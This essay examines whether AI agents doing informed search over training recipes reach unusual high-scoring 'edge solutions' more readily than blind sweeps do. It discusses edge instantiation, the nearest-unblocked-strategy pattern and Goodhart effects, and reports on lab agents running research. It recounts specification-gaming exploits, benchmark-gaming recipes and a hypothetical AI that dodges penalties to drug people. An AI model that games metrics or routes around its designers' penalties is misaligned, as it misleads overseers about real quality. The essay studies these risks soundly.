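# Informed search and blind sweeps: how each finds unusual, high-scoring training recipes

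## Training recipes, scores and the claim about edge solutions

A training recipe is everything a developer fixes before training a machine learning model: the code, the numerical settings, the data, and the loss to minimize or reward to maximize. Two recipes that use the same amount of computing can produce models of very different quality, and nobody can tell from a recipe alone how good its model will be. So developers try many recipes, score the resulting models and keep the recipes that scored best. For a long time people chose which recipes to try, often using simple programs that drew settings at random or worked through a grid. In 2026, AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps, do part of this work at the leading laboratories. Unlike a random draw, an agent can investigate why a recipe scored well and use what it finds to design the next one.

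### A training run and the search around it

A model can be treated here as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. It then computes the gradient, which is, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a short distance in the direction opposite to its gradient: **new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient**. For example, if a weight is 2.0, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 1.95. This procedure is called gradient descent, and each step uses only the gradient at the current weights. If the learning rate is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss may climb. If it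 is too low, the run ends before the model has learned much.

Large language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how well it does so. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) equivalently describes the loss as measuring how well the raw model can compress the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants in this stage, among other things. The training code still updates the weights by gradient steps, but it uses a reward instead of the prediction error.

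Suppose a small team wants a model that is good at school mathematics. Its first recipe has a data mix of 70% web pages, 20% computer code and 10% mathematics textbooks, and a learning rate of 0.0003. The team tests the trained model on a benchmark, a fixed set of 500 word problems, and it solves 41% of them. The team then raises the textbook share to 25%, cuts the web pages to 55%, doubles the learning rate and trains again from scratch. The new model solves 47%.

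Searching for a training recipe involves two loops. In the inner loop, gradient descent adjusts one model's weights during one run. The outer loop proposes recipes, trains a model with each, scores the models and selects what to try or keep. The score is called the metric, and here it is the share of word problems solved. If *r* is a recipe, *w(r)* the weights produced by training with it, and *M* the metric, the outer loop searches for the *r* that maximizes *M(w(r))*.

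The loops get very different information. The inner loop has a slope for every weight at every step. The outer loop normally gets one number per run, after paying for the whole run, and that number carries no hint about whether the textbooks or the learning rate did the good. The inner loop, for its part, never touches the benchmark. It lowers the loss on whatever data the recipe supplies, and the 500 word problems can influence the weights only through somebody's choice of recipe. (Developers can also use pretraining loss itself as a metric. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all, so it is useless for choosing between two recipes that differ only there.)

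Outer loops differ in how they pick the next recipe. A blind sweep tries recipes at random or on a fixed grid, regardless of earlier results. A grid of five data mixes and four learning rates, for example, takes twenty runs. Score-guided search uses earlier scores, for instance by trying more recipes close to the current best, but doesn't use any explanation of why that recipe did well. In informed search, an agent forms an explanation of the results and uses it to choose the next recipe. It might read the word problems the model got wrong, notice that most involve converting units, and write training data about units.

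That last move could be excellent teaching or it could be coaching for the test. The metric alone doesn't settle which.

### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

People suspected that very high scores and very strange solutions go together before research agents existed. In *Edge instantiation*, last edited in March 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered someone who has an outcome X in mind and gives an agent a scoring function F that sounds as if it should favour X. He argued that on many classes of problem, the maximum of F lies at an extreme edge of the solution space, where the solution looks to a person like a very unnatural instance of X or not like X at all.

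Yudkowsky's main example comes from Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring plan would be to fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. If the score counts smiles and matter is limited, the best plan makes each face as small as possible to fit in more of them. Size goes to an extreme because the goal doesn't include it. Yudkowsky relies here on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

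Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than saying the instructions were ambiguous. A random pick from the many outcomes an ambiguous goal allows might occasionally surprise the goal's author. Yudkowsky argues that picking the top-scoring outcome systematically moves the result toward the edge, and more thorough searching should make that worse.

Yudkowsky also considered the obvious repairs. An agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace, because its score rises with the amount of water. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other agents to carry the water. If the score is instead 1 for at least four buckets in the cauldron and 0 otherwise, the agent still gains by raising its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, which it does with more agents and more refilling. Letting it accept any plan with an expected score above 0.999 doesn't rule out flooding the room, since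 that plan also qualifies. If any stage of the agent's reasoning ranks candidate plans by its own criterion (Yudkowsky suggests a subroutine for saving disk space), that stage may put the flood first, and the later stages will accept it. He concluded that the problem is hard to fix with simple patches, not that it has no solution.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, describes the pattern in those failed repairs. A decision rule ranks X highest, so its designers add a penalty P meant to rule out X and everything like it. The new top choice is often X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. In the entry's example, an AI whose goal is human happiness starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, and the AI moves to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on the penalized list, then to an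 outside system that administers the heroin, then to paying humans to administer it, then to an advertising campaign. For periods in between, everything looks fixed, until the AI becomes able to consider more options.

The entry sets three preconditions. First, there must be a search process that, when X is blocked, can find an X′ that meets the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of X. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can check every square, so no close variant of the centre square can get around a ban on it. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programs don't meet this condition because checkmate is exactly what players mean by winning.

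Unlike checkmate, a high score on a language model benchmark does not always count as success. If the team with the word problems forbids any recipe that trains on the benchmark questions, the next-best recipe might train on paraphrases of them. If the team bans paraphrases too, the next might use translations, or ten thousand new problems written to the same templates. At some point in this series the recipes stop being cheating and become ordinary practice, but it is hard to say exactly where.

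### Why the idea is disputed for trained models

Yudkowsky was writing about advanced agents that consider possible plans, estimate what each would lead to and choose one that ranks very high. His argument about such agents needs few further assumptions, including that a capable optimizer doesn't automatically care what its designers meant and that human values are too complicated to write down in full. Greater capability makes the problem worse, because an agent that can search more plans will reach edges that a weaker one could not, and tests on the weaker one will have looked fine.

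Gradient descent doesn't fit this description well, because it starts at one point in the space of weights and takes small steps downhill rather than listing possible models and picking the highest scorer. Where it ends depends on the starting point, the data and the route. A model that would get a perfect score by bizarre means may exist without any downhill path leading to it. But gradient descent is still optimization, and if small steps can reach a gap in the reward, training may well lead there. People dispute whether we can infer much from "the maximum is weird" about a process that doesn't go to the maximum.

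A version of this disagreement took place in the comments under Arbital's entry. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, found the argument sound but read it as a case against one kind of design, an AI that pursues an explicitly defined goal with added penalties. He thought that such a design "looks totally doomed" and that reasonable people would therefore not build it. He added that AI researchers who are unconcerned about the problem may expect that sophisticated systems won't be agents with explicitly represented goals. Another commenter replied that the crux was whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space", and expected that even Christiano's preferred designs would do so somewhere once the details were filled in. Neither side was discussing training recipes. More recently, Quintin Pope has pressed the objection by arguing that gradient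 descent and the data it runs on determine what a model learns.

The outer loop complicates this because it compares candidates and keeps the highest scorer. Arbital's first precondition is, roughly, a planning agent "or some other search", and choosing recipes by benchmark score is a search in a rich domain with an inexact criterion. That search could reach extremes in the space of recipes, but whether an extreme recipe produces an extreme model depends in large part on the inner loop.

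### Edge solutions, the claim and the objection

An edge solution is a candidate that both has an extreme score and lies far from what people would normally try. A conventional recipe with a carefully tuned learning rate doesn't qualify, even if it scores very well, and neither does a bizarre recipe that scores badly.

A candidate can meet the definition whether or not it is any good. Yudkowsky's wording already covered both an unnatural instance of X and something that isn't X at all. In the first case, the edge solution is a real advance, such as an odd ordering of the training data that nobody had thought to try and that makes the model better at mathematics. In the second, it is an exploit, a candidate that scores well through a gap between the metric and what the metric was meant to measure. For example, if the word problems all have whole-number answers below 100, the recipe might train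 a model that is very good at guessing them. To tell the cases apart, the team needs a held-out test that the searcher never sees and whose result never feeds back into the search. Exploits can also come from ordinary recipes, as when benchmark questions accidentally leak into the training data.

The claim is that informed search reaches edge solutions, which are combinations of data, code and settings that a blind sweep would almost never sample. An agent can go straight to one if it works out why the metric rewards a recipe. Some of the recipes it finds this way will score well without being good.

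The objection is that the choice of recipe matters much less than this suggests. Whoever proposes the recipe, gradient descent still produces the weights by small local steps on the data, and that process determines what the model learns. We can therefore infer little about the resulting models from an analogy with agents that search over plans.

Training data is part of the recipe, so the outer loop can choose it, and gradient descent also uses it to update the model's weights.

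### How much of the outer loop AI agents run in late 2026

The claim matters in practice because agents do more than fetch results for human researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how AI's role inside the company changed. Chatbots supplied short snippets of code from 2023, agents edited whole files from 2025, and agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company described recursive self-improvement, its term for an AI designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, as "not there yet".

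In September Anthropic reported how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research the AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% in March. It collaborated on more than 90% and was fully autonomous in none of the work measured. About 30,000 agents were active on the main internal platform at any one time.

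"Led" here refers to ratings on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). At the second-highest level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while humans only supervise. Anthropic drew roughly 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude investigate how each kind of task gets done, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. The 26% is therefore a model's estimate of its own role and could be too high or too low.

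Outside evidence points the same way, but it is very uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace METR's reasoning.

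Google DeepMind was more reserved at first. In October its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Some components were automated, and humans were still involved.

The statements from late November go further. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, described agents that control part of the laboratory's computing budget, decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini and carry them out, which is clearly outer-loop work. Kavukcuoglu also said that full recursive self-improvement remains far off, and the company hasn't disclosed how much of the budget the agents control. Two days later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026)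 reported that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, in the looser sense of AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This need not contradict the October report, since AI can contribute a good deal to progress without speeding up the whole process very much.

None of these numbers measures the choice of recipes separately. Anthropic's index averages over hundreds of kinds of task, so the share of the outer loop that Claude runs could be well above or well below 26%.

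## How far a blind sweep can reach

A short program can run a blind sweep without an AI agent. Whether the sweep finds an edge solution depends mainly on how rare that solution is among the program's draws and how many runs the developer can pay for.

### The chance of a hit

Suppose a random draw has probability *p* of being one of the recipes we are looking for. If the draws are independent, all *n* runs miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1 in 10,000, a sweep of 300 runs has about a 3% chance of success. A 50% chance takes about 6,900 runs, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000.

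Good values for the usual settings are much less rare than this. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) drew settings at random for small language models. Of these, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million weights, and 28.1% did at 134 million. By the formula, a 95% chance of at least one such result takes 37 runs at the smaller size and nine or ten at the larger. A blind sweep therefore works well for routine tuning, and better as models grow.

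The probability *p* depends on the sweep as well as on the recipe, because a sweep can only draw options that someone has included in it. If the team with the school mathematics benchmark lets its program vary only the data mix and the learning rate, a recipe that includes newly written problems about converting units has *p* = 0, and no number of runs will find it.

### Why combinations are the hard case

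A recipe is often rare because several things have to be right at once. Suppose a recipe works only with a particular data mix, data order, learning rate and loss, and a random draw gets each one right one time in ten. The chance of getting all four right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A fifth requirement of the same kind would make it 1 in 100,000.

A proposer that gets each of the four choices right half the time succeeds on one try in 16, so it needs about 16 tries on average, compared with 10,000 for the random draw. On each choice, it is only five times better than chance, which is right one time in ten. But this advantage multiplies across the four choices, making the proposer 5⁴ = 625 times more likely to succeed on a given try. A sweep needs about 645 runs to match the proposer's chance of success on its first try.

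Both calculations assume that getting one choice right doesn't change the odds on the others. A program that draws every setting separately meets this assumption, at least if each setting has one fixed right value. An agent probably doesn't, because if it has correctly worked out why the metric rewards a recipe, it will tend to get all four choices right, and if its theory is wrong, it may miss all four. In the extreme case, where its guesses are always all right or all wrong, half of its tries succeed.

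The average of 16 also assumes that the tries are independent. An agent with a fixed false belief about the learning rate would repeat its mistake on every run and might never succeed. Random sampling avoids this problem and, given enough runs, will reach any recipe in the set it samples from.

This also assumes that getting three of the four choices right doesn't raise the score at all. If each right choice raised the score a little by itself, a score-guided search, unlike a blind sweep, could settle the data mix first, then the ordering, and so on, with about ten tries for each choice and forty in all.

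### Grid search and random search

In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012), Bergstra and Bengio explained why random draws usually do better than a fixed grid. If only one of two settings affects the score much, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of that setting in nine runs, while nine random draws test nine.

A grid wastes more runs with each setting that doesn't matter, because every added setting multiplies the number of runs by the number of values tried for it. Four settings with ten values each take 10,000 runs. A researcher who knew which settings were irrelevant could leave them out, but Bergstra and Bengio found that different settings mattered on different data sets.

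They also checked the argument against an earlier study in which models were tuned by grid and by hand. For ordinary neural networks, random search found models at least as good as those from pure grid search in a small fraction of the computing time. For deep belief networks, an older design with 32 settings to choose, random search statistically tied a careful mix of manual and grid search on four of seven data sets and beat it on one.

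Random search has this advantage because few settings matter, so it doesn't help find the four-way combination, where all four matter. The full grid is safer there because its 10,000 runs are certain to include the right combination, while 10,000 random draws miss it 37% of the time.

### What the best of many draws gains

Hit probability only distinguishes recipes inside the target region from those outside it. Another measure of a sweep's reach is how quickly the top score rises as the sweep gets longer. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. Using a hundred times as much computing therefore raises the expected top score by less than one and a half standard deviations.

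The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far keeping the best of *n* random draws shifts the results from those of a single draw. For each possible outcome, we divide its probability of being the best of *n* draws by its probability of coming up in a single draw. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, with each outcome weighted by its probability of being the best. The usual formula is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 3.6 for 100 draws and 8.2 for 10,000.

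Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. They studied language models that write *n* replies and keep the one with the highest reward. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With enough draws the better one is nearly always kept, but this only doubles its original probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large *n* becomes. The formula is close when every outcome is so unlikely that draws hardly ever repeat, which is normal for recipes with continuous settings.

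Keeping the best of *n* draws makes any region at most *n* times as likely as it was in one draw, whatever the metric. So 300 runs can raise the probability of landing in a 1-in-10,000 region to 3% at most. An agent that always proposed recipes from that region would have a divergence of ln 10,000, about 9.2, from the random draw. By the formula, a sweep needs about 27,000 runs to reach the same divergence.

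### Heavy tails

The top score grows slowly when scores follow a normal distribution, because extreme values are then very rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the chance of a score above *x* is 1/x² for every *x* above 1. The best of 100 draws then averages about 18, and the best of 10,000 averages about 177. Running a hundred times as many draws raises the average top score about tenfold, so longer sweeps continue to find much higher scores.

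If a score is true quality plus an error, whether a blind sweep's highest scorers are useful depends on which of the two produces the heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, selecting for a high score when the error is heavy-tailed can push the score up without limit while true quality stays about where it started. If the error has light tails and is independent of quality, harder selection keeps raising quality too. This is because an extremely high score most likely comes from one huge error when such errors are possible, but otherwise usually requires some real quality as well.

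The evidence is against heavy tails for ordinary settings. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 models with random settings in each of three scenarios: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a text classifier and training an image classifier. Near the best settings, the loss curves up like the bottom of a bowl, so each setting that matters can move by an amount proportional to √d while the loss stays within *d* of the lowest possible value. If γ settings matter, the share of random draws that come this close is proportional to d^(γ/2).

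This gives scores a hard limit, which the sweep approaches at a predictable rate. Ignoring noise between runs, halving the remaining gap takes twice as many runs if γ is 2 and four times as many if γ is 4. Between 34% and 57% of all random draws fell in the region this simple shape describes. In later work on small language models, Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that γ falls toward one as models get larger.

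However, these sweeps varied settings such as the learning rate and batch size inside fixed training code, and none of the options was an exploit. A benchmark score can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it stops at 100%, but nearly all of the mathematics team's recipes could still score between 35% and 50% while a handful that exploit the benchmark score 95%. A few hundred ordinary runs would fit a smooth curve closely without revealing that the handful exists.

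### Luck in the winning score

Scores are noisy, and the noise does not average out when a developer keeps only the top-scoring recipe. That recipe is usually both good and lucky, so its score overstates how good it is, an effect known as the winner's curse.

The 500 word problems make a convenient example. For a model that solves 47% of such problems in the long run, the score on any particular 500 varies with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Suppose a sweep trains 100 models that are all exactly this good. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 52.6% on average. That is a gain of nearly six points from luck alone, about as much as the team gained earlier by changing its data mix and learning rate. (All the models face the same 500 problems, so their errors are partly shared and the real inflation would be smaller.)

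In practice recipes also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal spread, half of the lead is real, and the share rises as noise falls. Lourie, He and Cho retrained each of several image classifier configurations 128 times, from a new random start each time. The standard deviation of the error rate was about 0.12 percentage points for all but the poorer configurations. With that much noise, the best of 100 identical recipes would look only about 0.3 points better than it is.

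Bergstra and Bengio devised a correction for experiments in which several trials nearly tie. They drew hypothetical scores for every trial from its error distribution, counted how often each trial came first, and averaged the test results weighted by those frequencies. In their illustration, a trial with an unremarkable validation score of about 77% reaches 80% on the test by chance. Averaging it with the trials that nearly tie with it lowers the estimate to about 76%.

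This kind of luck disappears when the team retrains the winning recipe and tests it on new problems, but an exploit may not. If the new problems also have whole-number answers below 100, a model that is good at guessing such answers will do just as well on them.

### Exploits that blind variation found

Programs with no understanding of their task have been finding exploits for decades, even though the odds of hitting a rare combination look very low. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprising results from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a set of candidates, then fill the next generation with randomly altered copies of the best ones.

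In one of the stories, from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could walk. The creatures were made of connected blocks in a simulated physical world, and he scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but he got tall, rigid creatures that covered ground quickly by falling over, and some added a somersault to get further. So he had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. His runs typically had 300 creatures per generation and lasted 50 to 100 generations, so if this run was the usual size, it scored at most about 30,000 creatures. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a machine with 32 processors.

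Another example comes from the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained a network of about 1.7 million weights to play it. In each iteration they made 798 copies of the network with random changes to the weights, played one game with each copy, and moved the weights toward an average of the 50 best. In one run the network learned to finish the first level and then hop about seemingly at random. Because of a bug, the game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score kept rising, to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score was around 24,000, and the game's original developers had not known about the bug.

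Finding that exploit took a lot of searching. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours and went through up to thousands of iterations, or on the order of a million games. Only one of three runs produced the near-million score. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues replayed the finished network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, 22 of the games ended with a low score.

Both searches made random changes but selected among them by score, so they were score-guided searches rather than blind sweeps in the strict sense. A slightly taller creature falls slightly faster and leaves more offspring, so the population can reach the falling towers by small steps that each improve the score, without any single draw having to get everything right. This shows that a search can find exploits without any account of why they score well. The evidence for purely random draws is thinner, although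 Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention work in which plain random search beat carefully designed methods on some Atari games.

We also can't estimate from the stories how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues chose them as standouts from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened.

Strange solutions aren't necessarily rare. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design the control software for a system that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected to wait many generations but got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The programs applied forces so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a very gentle landing. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici were similarly surprised when many of their small robots, which were supposed to drive toward a light, got there by spinning. They found that spinning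 took up a very large part of the space of possible controllers, while the textbook way of steering took up a tiny part.

A solution can be far from anything people would try and still be common among random draws. A blind sweep will find such an edge solution in a few dozen runs. Informed search has an advantage only for edge solutions that are rare under random sampling or outside the set of options the sweep samples from.

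### What a trial costs

These searches were possible because each trial took so little computation. A game of Q\*bert takes seconds on one processor. By contrast, Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, a trend that would take the largest runs past a billion dollars by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. At $100 million a run, the 6,900 runs needed for an even chance of finding a 1-in-10,000 recipe would cost $690 billion.

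Nobody sweeps at that scale. Developers try recipes on smaller models and use only the best one for the full-size run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data generation and other research. Even if the remaining $4.5 billion had all gone to random trials at $1 million each, those 4,500 trials would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a 1-in-10,000 recipe.

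A sweep takes far less compute with much smaller models. The compute for a run is proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, and developers usually increase both together, so it grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. At the smallest size, 6,900 runs therefore take about a tenth of the compute of a single billion-weight run. Some of those runs will fail, though. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave random search 24 hours on one GPU, and 56% of its roughly 568 short trials ran out of memory.

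Tiny models may not show the effect the team is looking for. A model with 4 million weights would solve practically none of the word problems, so its benchmark score would be almost useless for judging the recipe. The team would have to use pretraining loss instead, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues do. They rely on earlier work which found that models with the same loss have much the same abilities. This holds only while the pretraining data stays fixed, so they limit their method to changes in the model and its settings. A team that wants to search over training data can't rely on pretraining loss to compare recipes in the same way.

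## From using scores to explaining them

A blind sweep ignores earlier results when it picks the next recipe, and score-guided search uses only the scores. An agent doing informed search can also read the description of the metric, the training code, the logs of earlier runs and published research.

### What a search can do with scores alone

*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) defines black-box optimization as a search that can evaluate a function at any point but has no other information about it. Score-guided search treats training and testing a model as a function that takes a recipe and returns a score.

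The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a widely used method described by Watanabe (2023) in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, models good and bad recipes separately. Suppose the team with the school mathematics benchmark has tried 20 random combinations of learning rate and textbook share. TPE ranks them by score and labels a top fraction good, say 15%, which gives three good recipes and 17 bad ones. It places a small bell curve around each good recipe and averages these with one broad curve that covers the whole range. This gives a density *l(x)*, which is high where good recipes are common. TPE builds a second density, *g(x)*, from the bad recipes in the same way. It then draws some candidates from *l*, computes *l(x)/g(x)* for each, and proposes the one with the highest ratio. The team trains that recipe and adds its score to the record, and TPE splits the recipes again.

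TPE needs the ratio because a learning rate may be common among good recipes only because the program tried it often, and then it will be common among bad ones too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that *x* belongs in the top 15% is 0.15*l* / (0.15*l* + 0.85*g*). This is 15% when the two densities are equal and 64% when *l* is ten times *g*. So TPE picks the candidate most likely to join the good group, however small the improvement, and Watanabe notes that this makes it tend to search locally. On a standard test function, TPE took around 500 evaluations to find the best region when it always counted the same share of trials as good. When it shrank that share as trials accumulated, it explored more and took about 100.

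CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) instead draws recipes from a normal distribution and updates that distribution after each round. Each new recipe follows the rule **recipe = *m* + *σ* × a random draw from N(0, *C*)**. The mean *m* is the distribution's centre, the step size *σ* sets its overall width, and the covariance matrix *C* sets its shape and tilt. In one round, the program draws perhaps ten recipes, and the team trains a model with each and ranks them. The new mean is a weighted average of the best five or so, with more weight on the better ones. The program also updates *C* using the steps from the old mean to those recipes, which makes similar steps more likely in the next round. The step size grows when the mean keeps moving in the same direction and shrinks when its moves cancel out.

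If the best recipes combine a larger textbook share with a lower learning rate, the cloud stretches along that diagonal, and later proposals tend to change both settings together. CMA-ES can therefore learn that settings depend on each other, but it needs many runs to do so. By Hansen's rules of thumb, the covariance mostly reflects the last 4*n*² runs or so for *n* settings, which is 64 runs for four settings and 784 for fourteen. (CMA-ES also tracks the direction of recent moves, which speeds this up.)

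Neither method uses information about what a learning rate is, so renaming it "setting 2" would not change the proposals. Like a blind sweep, both methods try only the options a person has listed. In the earlier four-way combination, three right choices score no better than none, so both methods have to find the full combination by chance before the scores can guide them.

No method can avoid this on every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems of 1997 show that all methods that never repeat a candidate do equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates. A method beats random sampling only where its assumptions fit the problem. TPE and CMA-ES assume, roughly, that recipes close to good recipes tend to be good.

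### Random edits and language-model edits

A language model has different assumptions, which come from the text and code it learned from. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether these assumptions help when several changes have to be right at once. They worked in genetic programming, which applies evolutionary algorithms to computer programs.

Their test used a short function that takes four bits and returns 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. They introduced up to five bugs. The first four each misnamed one of the four variables, and the fifth took the remainder after dividing the sum by three instead of two. A random mutation operator and a language model each had to repair the function in a single edit. The model was small, with 300 million weights, and had learned from programmers' code changes on GitHub.

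Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs. With all five, it produced no working program in 100,000 trials, so its true success rate was probably below 3 in 100,000. The language model could repair all five, and its success rate dropped noticeably only at the fifth bug. In a second test, on a function with two wrong signs, the second wrong sign sharply reduced random mutation's success rate but did not affect the model's.

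For a random operator, the odds multiply as they did in the four-choice example, because it has to fix each misnamed variable separately by chance. A model that notices that the names in the sum don't match those in the function's first line can correct all four at once. The fifth bug is of a different kind and takes a separate insight, which would explain why the model's success rate fell there.

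The comparison favours the model in some ways. The functions are textbook exercises, and a comment in the code described what each should compute. The single-edit rule also prevented random mutation from fixing bugs one at a time, which it might do in a search that gave partial credit.

Larger systems soon used the same idea. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes how FunSearch used a language model to edit programs inside an evolutionary loop and found new mathematical constructions, and how AlphaEvolve extended the approach to algorithms and computer systems. In such systems, the model is typically given a few earlier programs with their scores and writes a new one in a single reply, without being able to run anything. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. The most common edit by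 far was adjusting numbers in the program, but changes to its structure were more likely to raise the score.

Other researchers gave the model more than a score. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) points out that programs with similar accuracy can fail for very different reasons, so its system also gives the model specific failed cases. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) adds a record of which component changes moved which metrics. On ten datasets, its search matched the final score of a rival system, AdaEvolve, after a median of 31 of 100 iterations.

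### One cycle of an informed agent

An agent that can run code can collect this kind of evidence itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, gave such an agent control of several searches, including one for a recipe to train an image classifier. The metric for that search was accuracy on 100 classes after five minutes of training.

The agent first compared several model designs and reached 65.75% accuracy. It then timed each training step and calculated that the model could make only 60 to 100 passes through the training data in five minutes. The code lowered the learning rate gradually over 200 passes, so every run ended while the rate was still high. The agent concluded that the score was mediocre because the model never got the small updates meant for the end of training. It tried shorter schedules, and accuracy rose to 79.86% with one of 100 passes.

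A sweep could also have found this if someone had included schedule length among its settings. But the agent chose that setting itself after a calculation that took almost no computing time.

The agent sometimes has to change its explanation after seeing the result of a run. While training a model to play Q\*bert, it doubled the number of games running in parallel, which roughly tripled the speed of data collection, but the reward stayed at 350. The agent concluded that the network was learning too little from the data it had, not that it was short of data. The agent then enlarged some of the network's layers, and the reward rose fivefold.

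Training logs are especially useful when a recipe fails. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes agents that look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The paper notes that evolutionary search judges each idea by its score alone. Suppose an idea scores badly because the gradients explode, growing so large that each update wrecks the model. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the earlier example, a gradient of 500 would move a weight from 2.0 to −48 in one step. Evolutionary search might abandon the whole direction because of the low score. An agent could see the exploding gradients in the log, fix the settings and rerun the idea, which might turn out to be strong. The paper uses this example to illustrate a pattern from the team's development runs, and the team did not validate that pattern at full scale.

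Li and colleagues recorded a similar real case. Their agent tried averaging the classifier's weights over the course of a run, and accuracy twice fell to about 1%, no better than guessing. The agent found that the averaging had left out some running statistics that the network needs to scale its inputs. Once it recomputed them, averaging improved accuracy from 83.47% to 83.94%. That gain is smaller than the usual spread between runs, so it may be partly luck, but the 1% score clearly came from a coding error rather than a bad idea.

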